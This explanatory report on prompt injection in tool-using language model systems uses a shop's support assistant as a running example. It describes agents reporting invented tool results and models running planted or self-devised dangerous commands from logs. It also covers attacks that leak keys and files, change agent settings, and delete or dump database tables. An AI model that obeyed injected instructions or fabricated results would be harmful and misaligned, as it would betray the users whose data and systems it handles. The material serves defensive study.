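# Prompt Injection, Code Execution and Database Access in Language Model Systems

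## How text in the context window comes to run as code

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. If the model can only answer in words, the damage is limited to its answer. But many companies now connect models to programs that run code, query databases or send messages, and in those systems the planted text can make the model issue a command that a computer carries out.

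A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This sequence is called the context window, and it contains everything that shapes the prediction apart from what the model learned in training. Paterson stresses in *"Disregard that!" attacks* that the context window covers the whole input, not only what the user types. In a chatbot, it holds the entire chat history. In a coding assistant, it also holds the code being fixed, the team's style guide and any documentation the model has looked up.

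### A shop and its support database

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an assistant built on a language model, and the assistant can look things up in the shop's support database. The database stores its data in tables, where each row records one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one kind of detail about it. Programs read or change the rows by sending queries, usually in a language called SQL. A program must log in before it can send a query, and the login determines which tables it may read and which it may change.

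| Table | Rows | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
| tickets | 40,000 | A request for help, with free text that the customer wrote |
| customers | 25,000 | A customer's name and contact details |
| orders | 120,000 | One purchase and its delivery status |
| integration_tokens | 60 | A secret key that the shop's software uses to log in to an outside service |

That makes 185,060 rows, most of which the shop's own systems produce. But anyone who can write to the shop can put whatever text they like in the tickets table.

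### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which complaint came up most often this week.

1. The application puts together a request. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool (here, one that accepts an SQL query) and the employee's question.
2. The model generates a tool call, which is a structured piece of text with the name of the tool and the arguments for it. In this case the argument is a query for the week's tickets.
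3. The application reads the call, sends the query to the database under its own login and collects the rows that come back.
4. The application sends the model a new request with everything from the first one, plus the model's call, plus the rows.
5. The model generates again. If the output is another tool call, the application goes back to step 3. If it is an answer, the employee sees it and the loop ends.

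A model that works in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude models and states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of the tool and, later, a result, but never the program behind the tool, so it cannot independently check what happened between the call and the result.

Step 4 needs the most attention because it returns the rows as text, which puts the customers' sentences in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. In Anthropic's format, the result is part of a message with the user's role and is labeled as a tool result. The label helps, but the model receives it as tokens, like the rest of the text.

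Developers used to write a separate connector to link each tool to each application. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works with; it holds the conversation and handles communication with the model. The host starts a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. The specification's diagram includes a database server.

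The specification also has a rule that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This limits what a server can learn but does not clean the text it sends back. Since the host gathers context from all of its clients, a web page and a database row can easily end up in the same context window. The standard has spread quickly. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026, though downloads include automated installs and so are a loose measure of use. Anthropic, which introduced the protocol, calls it the industry standard in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

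### Three meanings of "execution"

People use "the model ran code" to describe at least three different situations, and a lot of confusion about prompt injection comes from mixing them up.

In simulated execution, the model predicts what a program would print, but no program runs. The best-known demonstration is a post by Jonas Degrave on engraved.blog, which Willison (2022) linked to on 5 December 2022 in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* and described as giving "surprisingly realistic results". Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. He created a file and read it back, then wrote a short program for the first ten prime numbers, and ChatGPT gave the right ones. He also built and "ran" a Docker container, which is a packaged program with its own small environment. When he checked the simulated machine's hardware and network,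 it had no graphics card but did have an internet connection. On this imaginary internet he found a copy of ChatGPT, talked to it, and built another virtual machine inside it.

The "file" existed only as earlier text in the conversation, and there was no container or connection. To read the file back, the model predicted from that text what a terminal would print next. Training data contains many terminal sessions, tutorials and questions about error messages, so a model that has learned from them can produce correctly formatted output for almost any command. It can also get the content right for the first ten primes, because that list appears so often in the data.

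The timing in Degrave's post suggests that ChatGPT did not run his code. His prime-number program was deliberately inefficient and took 30 seconds on his own computer, yet ChatGPT "finished" it in about 10. Degrave joked that the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT spent the time generating a line of text, and the program's loops took no time because nothing ran them. The post also contains weak evidence of a live internet connection. The simulated internet offered version 1.12.1 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which came out in August 2022, although Degrave understood ChatGPT's training data to end in September 2021. Some later text may have slipped into the training data, or ChatGPT may have predicted a plausible next version number.

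A later paper, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), shows more exactly where the predictions go wrong. The researchers gave open-source coding models a program in a small C-like language, together with the language's formal rules. The models only had to predict whether the program would finish or stop with an error, and if it stopped, which rule it broke. The errors were common ones, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. In one variant, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign stood for subtraction. An interpreter following those rules would subtract, but the models did especially badly, which suggests that they relied on the symbols' usual meanings instead of applying the rules they were given. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. The median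 human-written program had 19 lines, and the median automatically generated one had 786.

Training can make models better at predicting what a program will output. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on written explanations of real program runs, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. The strongest model they trained both to solve competitive programming problems and to predict outputs correctly predicted the output of its own solutions on the first attempt 80.2% of the time on one problem set and 86.5% on another, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the officially released version of the same model. It was still wrong more than one time in ten on both sets. Stronger models may do better, but wrong predictions are harder to notice when most of a model's predictions are right.

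A code interpreter is a tool that actually runs code from the model and puts the output into the context window. Providers run some of these tools themselves. Anthropic's code execution tool, for example, runs on Anthropic's servers, where several searches or program runs can happen before the developer's application receives a response. The code can create real files and start real processes. What it can reach depends on the environment it runs in, and this reach is why attackers are interested in interpreters.

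In the third situation, the application runs the model's output in its own process. For example, a reporting tool might ask a model for a few lines of Python to draw a chart, then run the reply in the same Python interpreter that runs the tool. Those lines can access the application's memory, files, passwords and network connections because the operating system treats them as part of the application. Database queries written by a model are similar. The database engine runs them, but under the application's login and with all of that login's rights.

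A code interpreter and an application that runs the model's output can change things outside the text, but simulated execution cannot. If a chatbot with no tools prints a message that it has deleted the tickets table, the shop's 40,000 tickets are still in the table. Similarly, a tester who gets a chatbot to print a convincing list of server files has shown nothing about the server until somebody checks that a program produced the list.

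Simulated output can still cause harm, because people and programs act on it. Maimon and colleagues deliberately use it in place of real test results, because running code at scale is slow and needs careful isolation. They have the model predict the results and pick the solution with the most predicted passes, so a wrong prediction can select the wrong program.

Agents can also report a tool's result by accident when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined runs of 13 agents with stand-in tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The agents did this in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and these figures are lower bounds. In most cases, the model wrote the tool call and the final answer together, and the surrounding program checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run before making the call. The models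 were older, and the rates are specific to this set-up. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, issued tool calls in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% through a proper tool-calling interface.

A greater concern for developers is that the invented results often passed a crude check. This check looked for expected words in the answer and accepted 63.4% of the answers from Gemini-2.0-Flash. A stricter check, which compared the same answers with the calls actually made and the values the tools would return, accepted 5.6%.

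Once a false value is in the context window, later steps tend to build on it. Gurram tested this by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and it was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly. The misleading value came from a stand-in tool given the wrong argument. An invented result enters the context window in much the same way, so there is little reason to expect agents to be more suspicious of it.

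### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Paterson gives the example of a mobile phone company whose support chatbot can look up accounts, send text messages and change a customer's balance. A customer tells it to ignore its instructions and send a payment demand to every other customer. The developer can add a line warning the model about such attacks, but the attacker can then write a more dramatic message, and both are only adding text to the same context window.

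In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where a model will read it while working for somebody else, instead of prompting the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first full account of this attack. It argues that researchers had previously assumed the user was the attacker, which mostly meant people attacking their own chatbot sessions. Once a model retrieves documents, an outsider can attack other people's sessions.

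Greshake and colleagues sort the attacks by how the injected text reaches the model. An attacker can put it on a web page that a search later retrieves, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. A user can copy it from a website without noticing. An attacker can also hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. These demonstrations show that the attacks worked on systems from early 2023, but they don't give a success rate for current ones.

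Their paper says that retrieved text can act as "arbitrary code", a term that security people normally use for an attacker running any program they like on someone's machine. Here the term is an analogy, meaning that the retrieved text controls the model roughly as a program controls a computer. Whether any real program runs depends on the tools the model has. A poisoned web page can cause a chatbot without tools to write a misleading summary, and can cause an agent with a code interpreter or a database login to issue a command.

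Restricting the chat box to trusted users therefore doesn't protect the system. Paterson points out that the risk comes from any untrusted material, and that a strict input format doesn't remove it if even one field holds free text. The shop's tickets table has such a field in all 40,000 rows, so an honest employee who asks about this week's complaints can still bring an attacker's instructions into the context window.

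### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Suppose the shop's website has a page where customers type an email address to find an order, and a careless developer builds the query by inserting the typed text directly into an SQL command. The database receives a single string and uses punctuation, such as quotation marks, to separate the command from the value. A customer who types the right punctuation can end the value early, and the database will parse the rest of the typed text as part of the command.

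Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, for example:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The application sends the command and the typed text separately. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, does so without using the typed text, so no punctuation in that text can change the structure when it fills the gap. The database treats whatever the customer types as an email address. If the customer types a command, the database looks for an order with that text as its email address and finds none.

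A language model has no parser that separates instructions from data, as a database does for parameterised queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this makes the comparison dangerous, because security engineers who know SQL injection expect an equivalent fix and there is nowhere inside the model to put one. Greshake and colleagues describe retrieval as blurring the line between data and instructions. David C makes the stronger claim that the model never had such a line and only predicts the next token. Developers can label some text as data, and training can teach a model to give such text less weight. These measures make attacks harder but don't give the guarantee that a parser gives, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised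 queries fixed SQL injection.

He suggests a different comparison, to the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he says a language model is confusable by nature, so a developer should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model has.

In the shop, a support ticket can carry a prompt injection even when the website prevents SQL injection. Suppose a customer fills in the help form with instructions for the assistant. The website saves the text with a parameterised query, so the database treats it as a value and stores it unaltered in the tickets table. Some days later, an employee asks about the week's complaints, and the assistant fetches the row, which brings the customer's text into the context window. If the model follows the instructions, its next tool call contains a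 query chosen by the customer. The database runs the query because it is valid SQL and comes from the application's own login.

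## How injected text gets code executed in a session

Besides database queries, a model's tool calls can include running whole programs that it writes, using a code interpreter. Suppose the shop adds an interpreter to its support assistant so that staff can ask for charts. An employee uploads a spreadsheet of this month's refunds and asks whether the week's complaints explain them. To answer, the assistant has to read the support tickets and write Python. One of the tickets contains an attacker's instructions.

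1. The assistant fetches the tickets, and the attacker's text enters the context window with the rest.
2. The model generates its next output from everything in the window. If the planted text looks like part of the job, such as a note on how staff should prepare refund data, the model may treat it as a step in the employee's task.
3. The model writes code for that step and puts it in a tool call.
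4. The code interpreter runs the code. It will reject invalid Python, but it has no way to tell which lines the employee wanted and which the attacker wanted.

The attacker doesn't have to write any code, because the model can write it from a description in plain English. A filter that searches incoming tickets for suspicious code could therefore find nothing.

In July 2026, somebody tried this on Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, by filing what looked like an ordinary bug report on the project's public GitHub page. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found that the report contained an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but which an agent receives with the raw text. The comment addressed the agent that checks for duplicate reports, told it that it was in maintenance mode, and gave it an operating-system command to run. The command would have encoded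 the project's GitHub access token and stored it in a variable with a harmless-looking name. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million reports, proposed code changes and comments, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. The attacks they found in public were rare and mostly weak, but they searched only for text hidden from human readers, so they would have missed an attack written as a plausible note in plain view.

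### Where the code runs

What the attacker gains depends on which computer runs the code. The table compares the three places where the code usually runs. Environment variables are named values that the operating system gives a program when the program starts, and developers often keep secret keys in them.

| What the code may reach | The application's own process | The provider's sandbox | The user's own machine |
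|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Any upload the application can read, possibly from several users | Files uploaded to that session | Any file the user's account can open |
| Environment variables | The application's, often including its keys | The sandbox's own | Those of the user's terminal |
| Stored credentials | Database logins and API keys | Only what the user uploads or pastes | SSH keys, cloud credentials, developer tokens |
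| Network access | The server's, sometimes including internal systems | Whatever the provider allows | The user's own connection, unless a sandbox blocks it |
| Later turns | Everything the process handles until it restarts | Files and history of the session | The session, plus settings that future sessions load |

MathGPT, a public web application, ran model-written code on its own server. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic but could write short programs that did it correctly, so MathGPT had it turn each question into Python, ran the Python, and displayed the code and the answer. A user tried several ways of overriding the application's prompt and eventually got the model to write code that gave access to the server's environment variables and the application's GPT-3 key. The user also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which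 makes a service unavailable. MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, notes that a thief could have used the key at MathGPT's expense.

This was direct prompt injection, since the attacker was the user. The developers responded by replacing the key, which made the stolen one useless, and filtering certain prompts. An attacker can still look for wording that the filter misses, and neither step separates the code from the application's secrets. In February 2023, Willison (2023) quoted someone who had read out the key of a well-known GPT-3 application. That person said that a malicious user can run more or less anything if an application runs the model's reply directly, for example with `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. The mistake was common in the frameworks developers use to build such applications. PromptRiskDB's *LLMSmith* summarises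 research that found 20 flaws in 11 of these frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, that allowed remote code execution, which means that an outsider can run programs on someone else's computer.

A provider's sandbox keeps the code away from the application's server. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, ChatGPT starts a container for a conversation when the user uploads a file or the model needs to run code. The container separates the code from the host's other programs, but the code can still access the user's files because the tool is meant to work on them.

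In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a web page could get ChatGPT to leak an uploaded file. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole* describes how a journalist reproduced the attack. He uploaded a file with a made-up password and API key, then pasted in the address of a web page he had written. The page contained a weather forecast and instructions to collect the uploaded files, encode their contents and add them to a web address on his server. ChatGPT summarised the weather and followed the instructions, and the password appeared in his server's log. He got the same result with a spreadsheet.

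The attack was unreliable. ChatGPT sometimes refused to load the page and sometimes replied that it was not allowed to send data this way. In other sessions it put the data into a link that the user had to click. A sandbox with no internet connection would not have stopped this version, because the user's browser would send the data.

On a developer's own machine, the code can reach much more. A file named AGENTS.md normally contains a project's instructions for coding agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious one on a customer's computer, and that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When the researchers opened OpenAI's coding agent Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed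 the package named in the file. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The file was long and looked like dull engineering guidelines. Codex refused when the file was replaced with a short request to install the package.

Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool and needed a different attack. About half the time, it saved a settings change that sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. The rates are rough because the article gives percentages without the number of attempts, and Forever Security sells protection against such attacks. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a separate test of the browsers built into coding tools, in which Forever Security collected SSH keys (which log a developer in to other computers),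 files of environment variables and package-publishing tokens from one machine.

### The Semantic Kernel flaws

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in it that let attackers use injected text to run programs on the computer hosting the agent. In both, the model filled in the arguments of a tool call, as it was supposed to, and the framework used them without adequate checks.

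The first flaw was in a search tool. Microsoft's example is an agent that finds hotels. A user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with the city set to "Paris", and the framework narrows down the hotels with a small filter before ranking them. By default, it made the filter by pasting the model's value into a line of Python:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

It then ran that line with `eval()`, so a city name with the right punctuation could turn into code, as in SQL injection.

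The framework's developers had anticipated malicious filters, so the framework checked each filter before running it. The filter had to be a single expression of the kind shown above and could not contain names from a list of dangerous ones. It also ran without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers bypassed these protections with code that fitted inside a valid expression and used names missing from the list. The code didn't need the built-in functions because it started from an ordinary Python object and went through the language's type system to reach a function that runs operating-system commands. One prompt was enough to open the calculator on the computer running the agent.

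An attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input, and the agent had to use this search tool with the framework's in-memory store and default settings. Microsoft (2026) published the official entry for the flaw on 10 March. The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, mostly replaces the list of forbidden names with lists of what a filter may contain, such as comparisons, basic arithmetic and a few safe functions. This design is sturdier because it forbids anything the developers forgot about by default.

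The second flaw involved Semantic Kernel's tool for running Python in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host computer copy files in and out of the container. In the .NET version of the framework, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

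An attacker could first inject an instruction for the agent to write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it could not harm the host. A second injected instruction would have the agent download the script into the host's Windows startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in. The upload function had a similar flaw and could copy private files, such as SSH keys, from the host into the sandbox. Both attacks used functions that the framework had left exposed, without breaking the container's isolation.

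Microsoft removed the marking that let the model call the download function, and added a check on file locations for developers who call it from their own code. Versions 1.71.0 and later of the .NET package are safe from this attack. Microsoft tells developers to treat any tool parameter a model can influence as attacker-controlled input, and argues that neither flaw was a fault in the model. This seems right as far as the fixes go, since both worked without any change to a model. Ordinary engineering was therefore enough to fix these two flaws, but prompt injection itself still has no such fix.

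### How often the attacks work

Microsoft's demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often a model goes along with one. Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, measured this for two open-source code interpreter agents. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the structure of the code first and runs it in a sandbox. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

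- Direct prompt injection puts the harmful request in the user's message.
- Indirect prompt injection puts it in the output of a tool.
- Memory poisoning gives the agent a made-up conversation history, in which it carried out a similar request and the user praised it.
- A prompt-based backdoor adds a rule to the developer's instructions that takes effect when a certain word appears.

The study ran the agents in real Docker containers and checked for changes to files and running processes after each attempt. An attack counted as successful if the check found the effect, whatever the agent had written, because an agent can refuse in its reply and still run the code. The study ran 57,000 tests in total across 25 scenarios. The table gives the attack success rates for requests in ordinary language, and each single-model figure is based on 750 tests.

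| Agent and model | Memory poisoning | Indirect injection | Direct injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87.1% | 69.6% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-4o | 79.1% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 59.3% |
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-5-mini | 63.6% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 13.7% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, average of four models | 70.9% | 76.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |

Across both agents, the average was 56.3%. The four OpenCodeInterpreter models were three small ones trained for that agent, plus GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison.

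The 76.5% figure shows that OpenCodeInterpreter's checks and sandbox don't stop malicious code very well, but it is misleading as a measure of prompt injection. The researchers replaced the model's code with malicious code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. The OpenInterpreter rates better reflect a real attack because the model had to read the planted text and write the code itself. Memory poisoning and backdoors also assume an attacker who can already edit the conversation history or the developer's instructions, which a customer filling in a help form normally can't do.

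The scenarios also vary a lot in seriousness. Some involve deleting sensitive files or giving an attacker remote control. Others involve code with a missing default case, a bug that an honest programmer might write and that it would be strange for a model to refuse, so the overall average is higher than it would be for plainly harmful requests alone.

The comparison of wording is more reliable. With the six main models, attacks described step by step in English succeeded 62.5% of the time, against 48.4% for attacks that supplied the code. Ba and colleagues suggest that a description contains no code for a filter to match, and that the model can write the harmful program in syntax the filter was not designed to catch.

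*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests a narrower situation in which the attacker needs no special access. Companies increasingly use agents to find out why a cloud service has failed. These agents read logs (records of events and errors), and some can also run commands to fix the problem. When a user's input causes an error, the software often copies that input into the log. In the shop, a customer could type something that makes the order page fail, and that text would be in the log when an engineer asks an agent to investigate.

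Shah wrote 42 log entries and similar records, of which 32 contained an attack and 10 were harmless, for comparison. He gave them to eight models under three sets of instructions. The "active" prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should only report, not run fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out a fix as soon as it found one. Each model received each entry five times per prompt, which makes 160 attack trials per model under each prompt. The test software intercepted the commands instead of running them, so the rates measure what the models tried to do.

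| Model | Ran the planted command exactly, active prompt | Ran any dangerous command, active prompt | Ran the planted command exactly, passive prompt | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
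| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Adding two sentences to the instructions nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the models, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30.0% of trials after being told not to execute fixes. A company that buys an agent to repair its systems can't use this passive prompt without giving up the repairs.

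Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word. This is the best result here, but it slightly overstates Sonnet's safety, because in 19.4% of trials Sonnet ran a different dangerous command that it had come up with itself. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably contributed, even though Sonnet recognised the injection in 71.9% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so its rate is much weaker evidence of the injection's effect. Llama's rate on harmless logs was 44%, which suggests that part of its problem is a habit of running whatever looks like a command, whether or not an attacker planted it.

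Whether a model ran a planted command depended heavily on how the log entry disguised it. GPT-4o resisted all five times when the entry openly claimed to override the system, but ran the command all five times when the entry cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that the log documented the solution. Reading a log this way is reasonable when nobody is attacking, which is why these instructions are hard for models to reject. Gemini once recognised an attack, removed the suspicious web address from the command and ran the rest.

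Shah also tested several security filters. Azure's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although they detected the same text when he removed the log formatting around it. Six of the attacks were designed to make the model run an outsider's program on the machine. Under the active prompt, six of the eight models attempted this at least some of the time, but neither Claude model did under any prompt.

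Most of the models in these two studies are no longer the newest, and two later benchmarks found lower success rates with different attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models ranging from the retired Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4. An AI judge rated 19.6% of its attack runs as successful, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attacks within a single session succeeded in 7 of 30 cases against Codex (23.3%) and 5 of 30 against Claude Code (16.7%). Some of the drop is probably due to better models, but the tasks and the definitions of success also changed, so the figures don't establish a trend.

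### Is code in the sandbox an intended feature?

OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, excludes code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox. In the rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI writes, "This is an intended product feature." The page is undated, but Willison quoted the same rule in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in November 2024 and remarked that it was more useful than the official documentation.

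OpenAI's rule is reasonable because a code interpreter exists to run code, so a person who gets it to list the sandbox's files has used the product normally. An actual escape from the sandbox still counts, but people who think they have escaped must submit the output of a command that identifies the operating system, because many things inside a sandbox can be mistaken for an escape. The rules also exclude cases where the model only pretends to be a computer. Both exclusions save OpenAI from reading reports about attacks that never happened.

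But the rule is based on where the code ran, regardless of who wanted it to run. When the shop's employee asks for a chart, the model is supposed to write code that opens the refund spreadsheet. If a customer's ticket leads the model to write nearly the same code and send the contents to the customer, the employee's data has leaked even if the program never leaves the sandbox. In the 2023 leak, the attacker didn't need to escape the sandbox because the password was already inside it. The sandbox is designed to protect OpenAI's computers from ChatGPT's users, so it doesn't protect a user's uploads from instructions in a web page that the user asks ChatGPT to read.

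In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, a safety bug bounty, that accepts some reports of this kind (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time, which keeps out flukes but also excludes less reliable attacks that could still be useful to a criminal. An attack that works on one user in five would still affect many people if it were on a busy web page.

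### How injected text outlasts the request

*New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023) describes the model as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests and the application has to resend the history each time. If a poisoned ticket enters the history at nine o'clock, the attacker's text is still in the session when the employee uploads the refund spreadsheet at ten. Earlier messages are also exposed. In one of MITRE's cases from 2023, a malicious website used ChatGPT's plugins to take control of a session and send out the conversation so far.

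The agent may carry out the attacker's instruction and then return to the original task, so an employee would often see nothing odd and have no reason to close the session. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls this a covert success and tests four models with attacks designed to produce it. The attacks ran within a single exchange, so the results don't show whether a user would notice later in a longer conversation.

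When a long conversation fills the context window, many applications replace the older messages with a summary that the model writes. The summary may leave out the attacker's instruction, or it may keep it, perhaps as a preference or an unfinished step, without the label that marked it as a tool result. The instruction then looks to the model like part of the agreed plan. CIBER's memory poisoning tests suggest that this could be dangerous, because the agent was more likely to carry out a harmful request when given a history of harmful requests it had supposedly carried out. However, the researchers wrote that history themselves, and an attacker working through a summary would have less control over the wording.

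Some agents also keep notes in files that they read at the start of every session. OpenClaw, a personal agent, has one file for instructions, one for memories and one for facts about the user. *AutoRedClaw* planted text in each of these and counted how often the agent later did what the attacker wanted. Across four models, the rates were 60.0% to 96.7% for the instructions file, 43.3% to 93.3% for the memory file and 46.7% to 90.0% for the user file. The agents often completed the user's task as well, so a user might have seen no reason to check the files.

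Changed settings can last even longer because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model again. In Forever Security's attack on Codex, the new settings applied to the whole computer, and every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the developer opened. The company advises anyone who finds a planted file to replace their login token, since a thief can keep using the old one.

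Starting a new conversation clears the shop's conversation history, but it doesn't change or delete a memory file, a settings file or the original ticket. The ticket stays in the database and will enter the context window again the next time somebody asks about that week's complaints.

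## How a question to a chatbot becomes a harmful SQL query

The shop's support assistant is a text-to-SQL system, which turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. Companies build such systems into customer-service bots and sales dashboards so that people who don't know SQL can get answers from a database. Developers usually start from a framework such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, which supplies the instructions for the model and the code that runs its queries. An insecure default in one framework can therefore turn up in many applications.

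### The text-to-SQL cycle

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a 2025 conference paper, describe how LangChain answered a question.

1. LangChain fills in a template. The template tells the model that it is a database expert, lists the tables and columns it may use (the database's schema) and ends with the user's question. It also sets out labelled fields for the question, the query, the query's result and the answer.
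2. The model continues the text by writing a query, and stops when it gets to the label for the result.
3. LangChain cuts the query out of the model's output and runs it on the database.
4. LangChain adds the rows to the same text and sends everything to the model again, and the model fills in the answer.

When an employee asks the shop's assistant how many orders are late, the model might write this query:

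`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'late'`

The database returns a number, and the model puts it into a sentence. LangChain's default template also included instructions to limit the number of rows, select only the columns needed and use only columns that exist. These instructions help the model write working queries, but none of them prohibited changing the data.

An attacker's text can enter this cycle in the question (step 1), which is direct prompt injection, or in the rows (step 4), which is indirect prompt injection. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents and databases, describes the indirect form as the typical case.

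LangChain offered the cycle in two versions. A chain writes one query per question, while an agent can write more queries after seeing the first rows, so it can answer harder questions. In a chain, text planted in a row reaches the model after the only query has run, so it can corrupt the answer but not the database. In an agent, the same text can influence the next query.

Pedro and colleagues introduced the name prompt-to-SQL injection, or P2SQL injection, for input that leads a model to write a harmful query, but the attack is a little older. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, tested six commercial applications by hiding SQL inside an ordinary question. If a user asks which wizards belong to Hogwarts, the system copies the word "Hogwarts" into the query as a value. The researchers put punctuation and a command where the name should be,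 and the system copied those too. On Baidu's platform for building chatbots, the attack revealed the name of the database user and the server's private IP address. Baidu rated all the flaws the researchers reported as "Highly Dangerous". The other five applications, including ChatGPT, wrote potentially harmful SQL.

Peng's attack is ordinary SQL injection passed through a model, and the attacker still has to know SQL. In a P2SQL injection, the attacker can make the request in plain English and let the model write the SQL command. Parameterised queries can't prevent this, because the model writes the whole command. Pedro and colleagues reject the usual SQL sanitising tools for the same reason, since the finished query contains no suspicious insertion for them to find.

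### Seven attacks on a job market

To find out what an attacker could do, Pedro and colleagues built a small job-market website with a chatbot. Its database had a table of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings, each with a free-text description written by whoever posted the job. The chatbot's login could read every table and run any type of SQL command. The attacker had only a web browser and did not know the source code or the database schema.

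The attacker first asked the chatbot about its tables and columns, which neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex prevented. The attacker then chose a target query and reworded the prompt until the model produced it. The researchers ran seven representative attacks 20 times each against GPT-3.5. They also reproduced the attacks on a LlamaIndex version of the website.

| Attack | What it did | Success, chain | Success, agent |
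|---|---|---|---|
| Table deletion | Deleted the users table | 100% | 100% |
| Record change | Changed records after a request in plain English | 100% | 100% |
| Table dump | Listed every user's details | 100% | 100% |
| Write-rule bypass | Changed the database despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Read-rule bypass | Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Answer manipulation | Made the chatbot tell other users there were no jobs | 100% | 60% |
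| Account takeover | Replaced another user's email address | Not possible | 100% |

The first three used LangChain's default template, which didn't prohibit anything, so the attacker could simply ask for what they wanted. The researchers added rules to the template for the other four.

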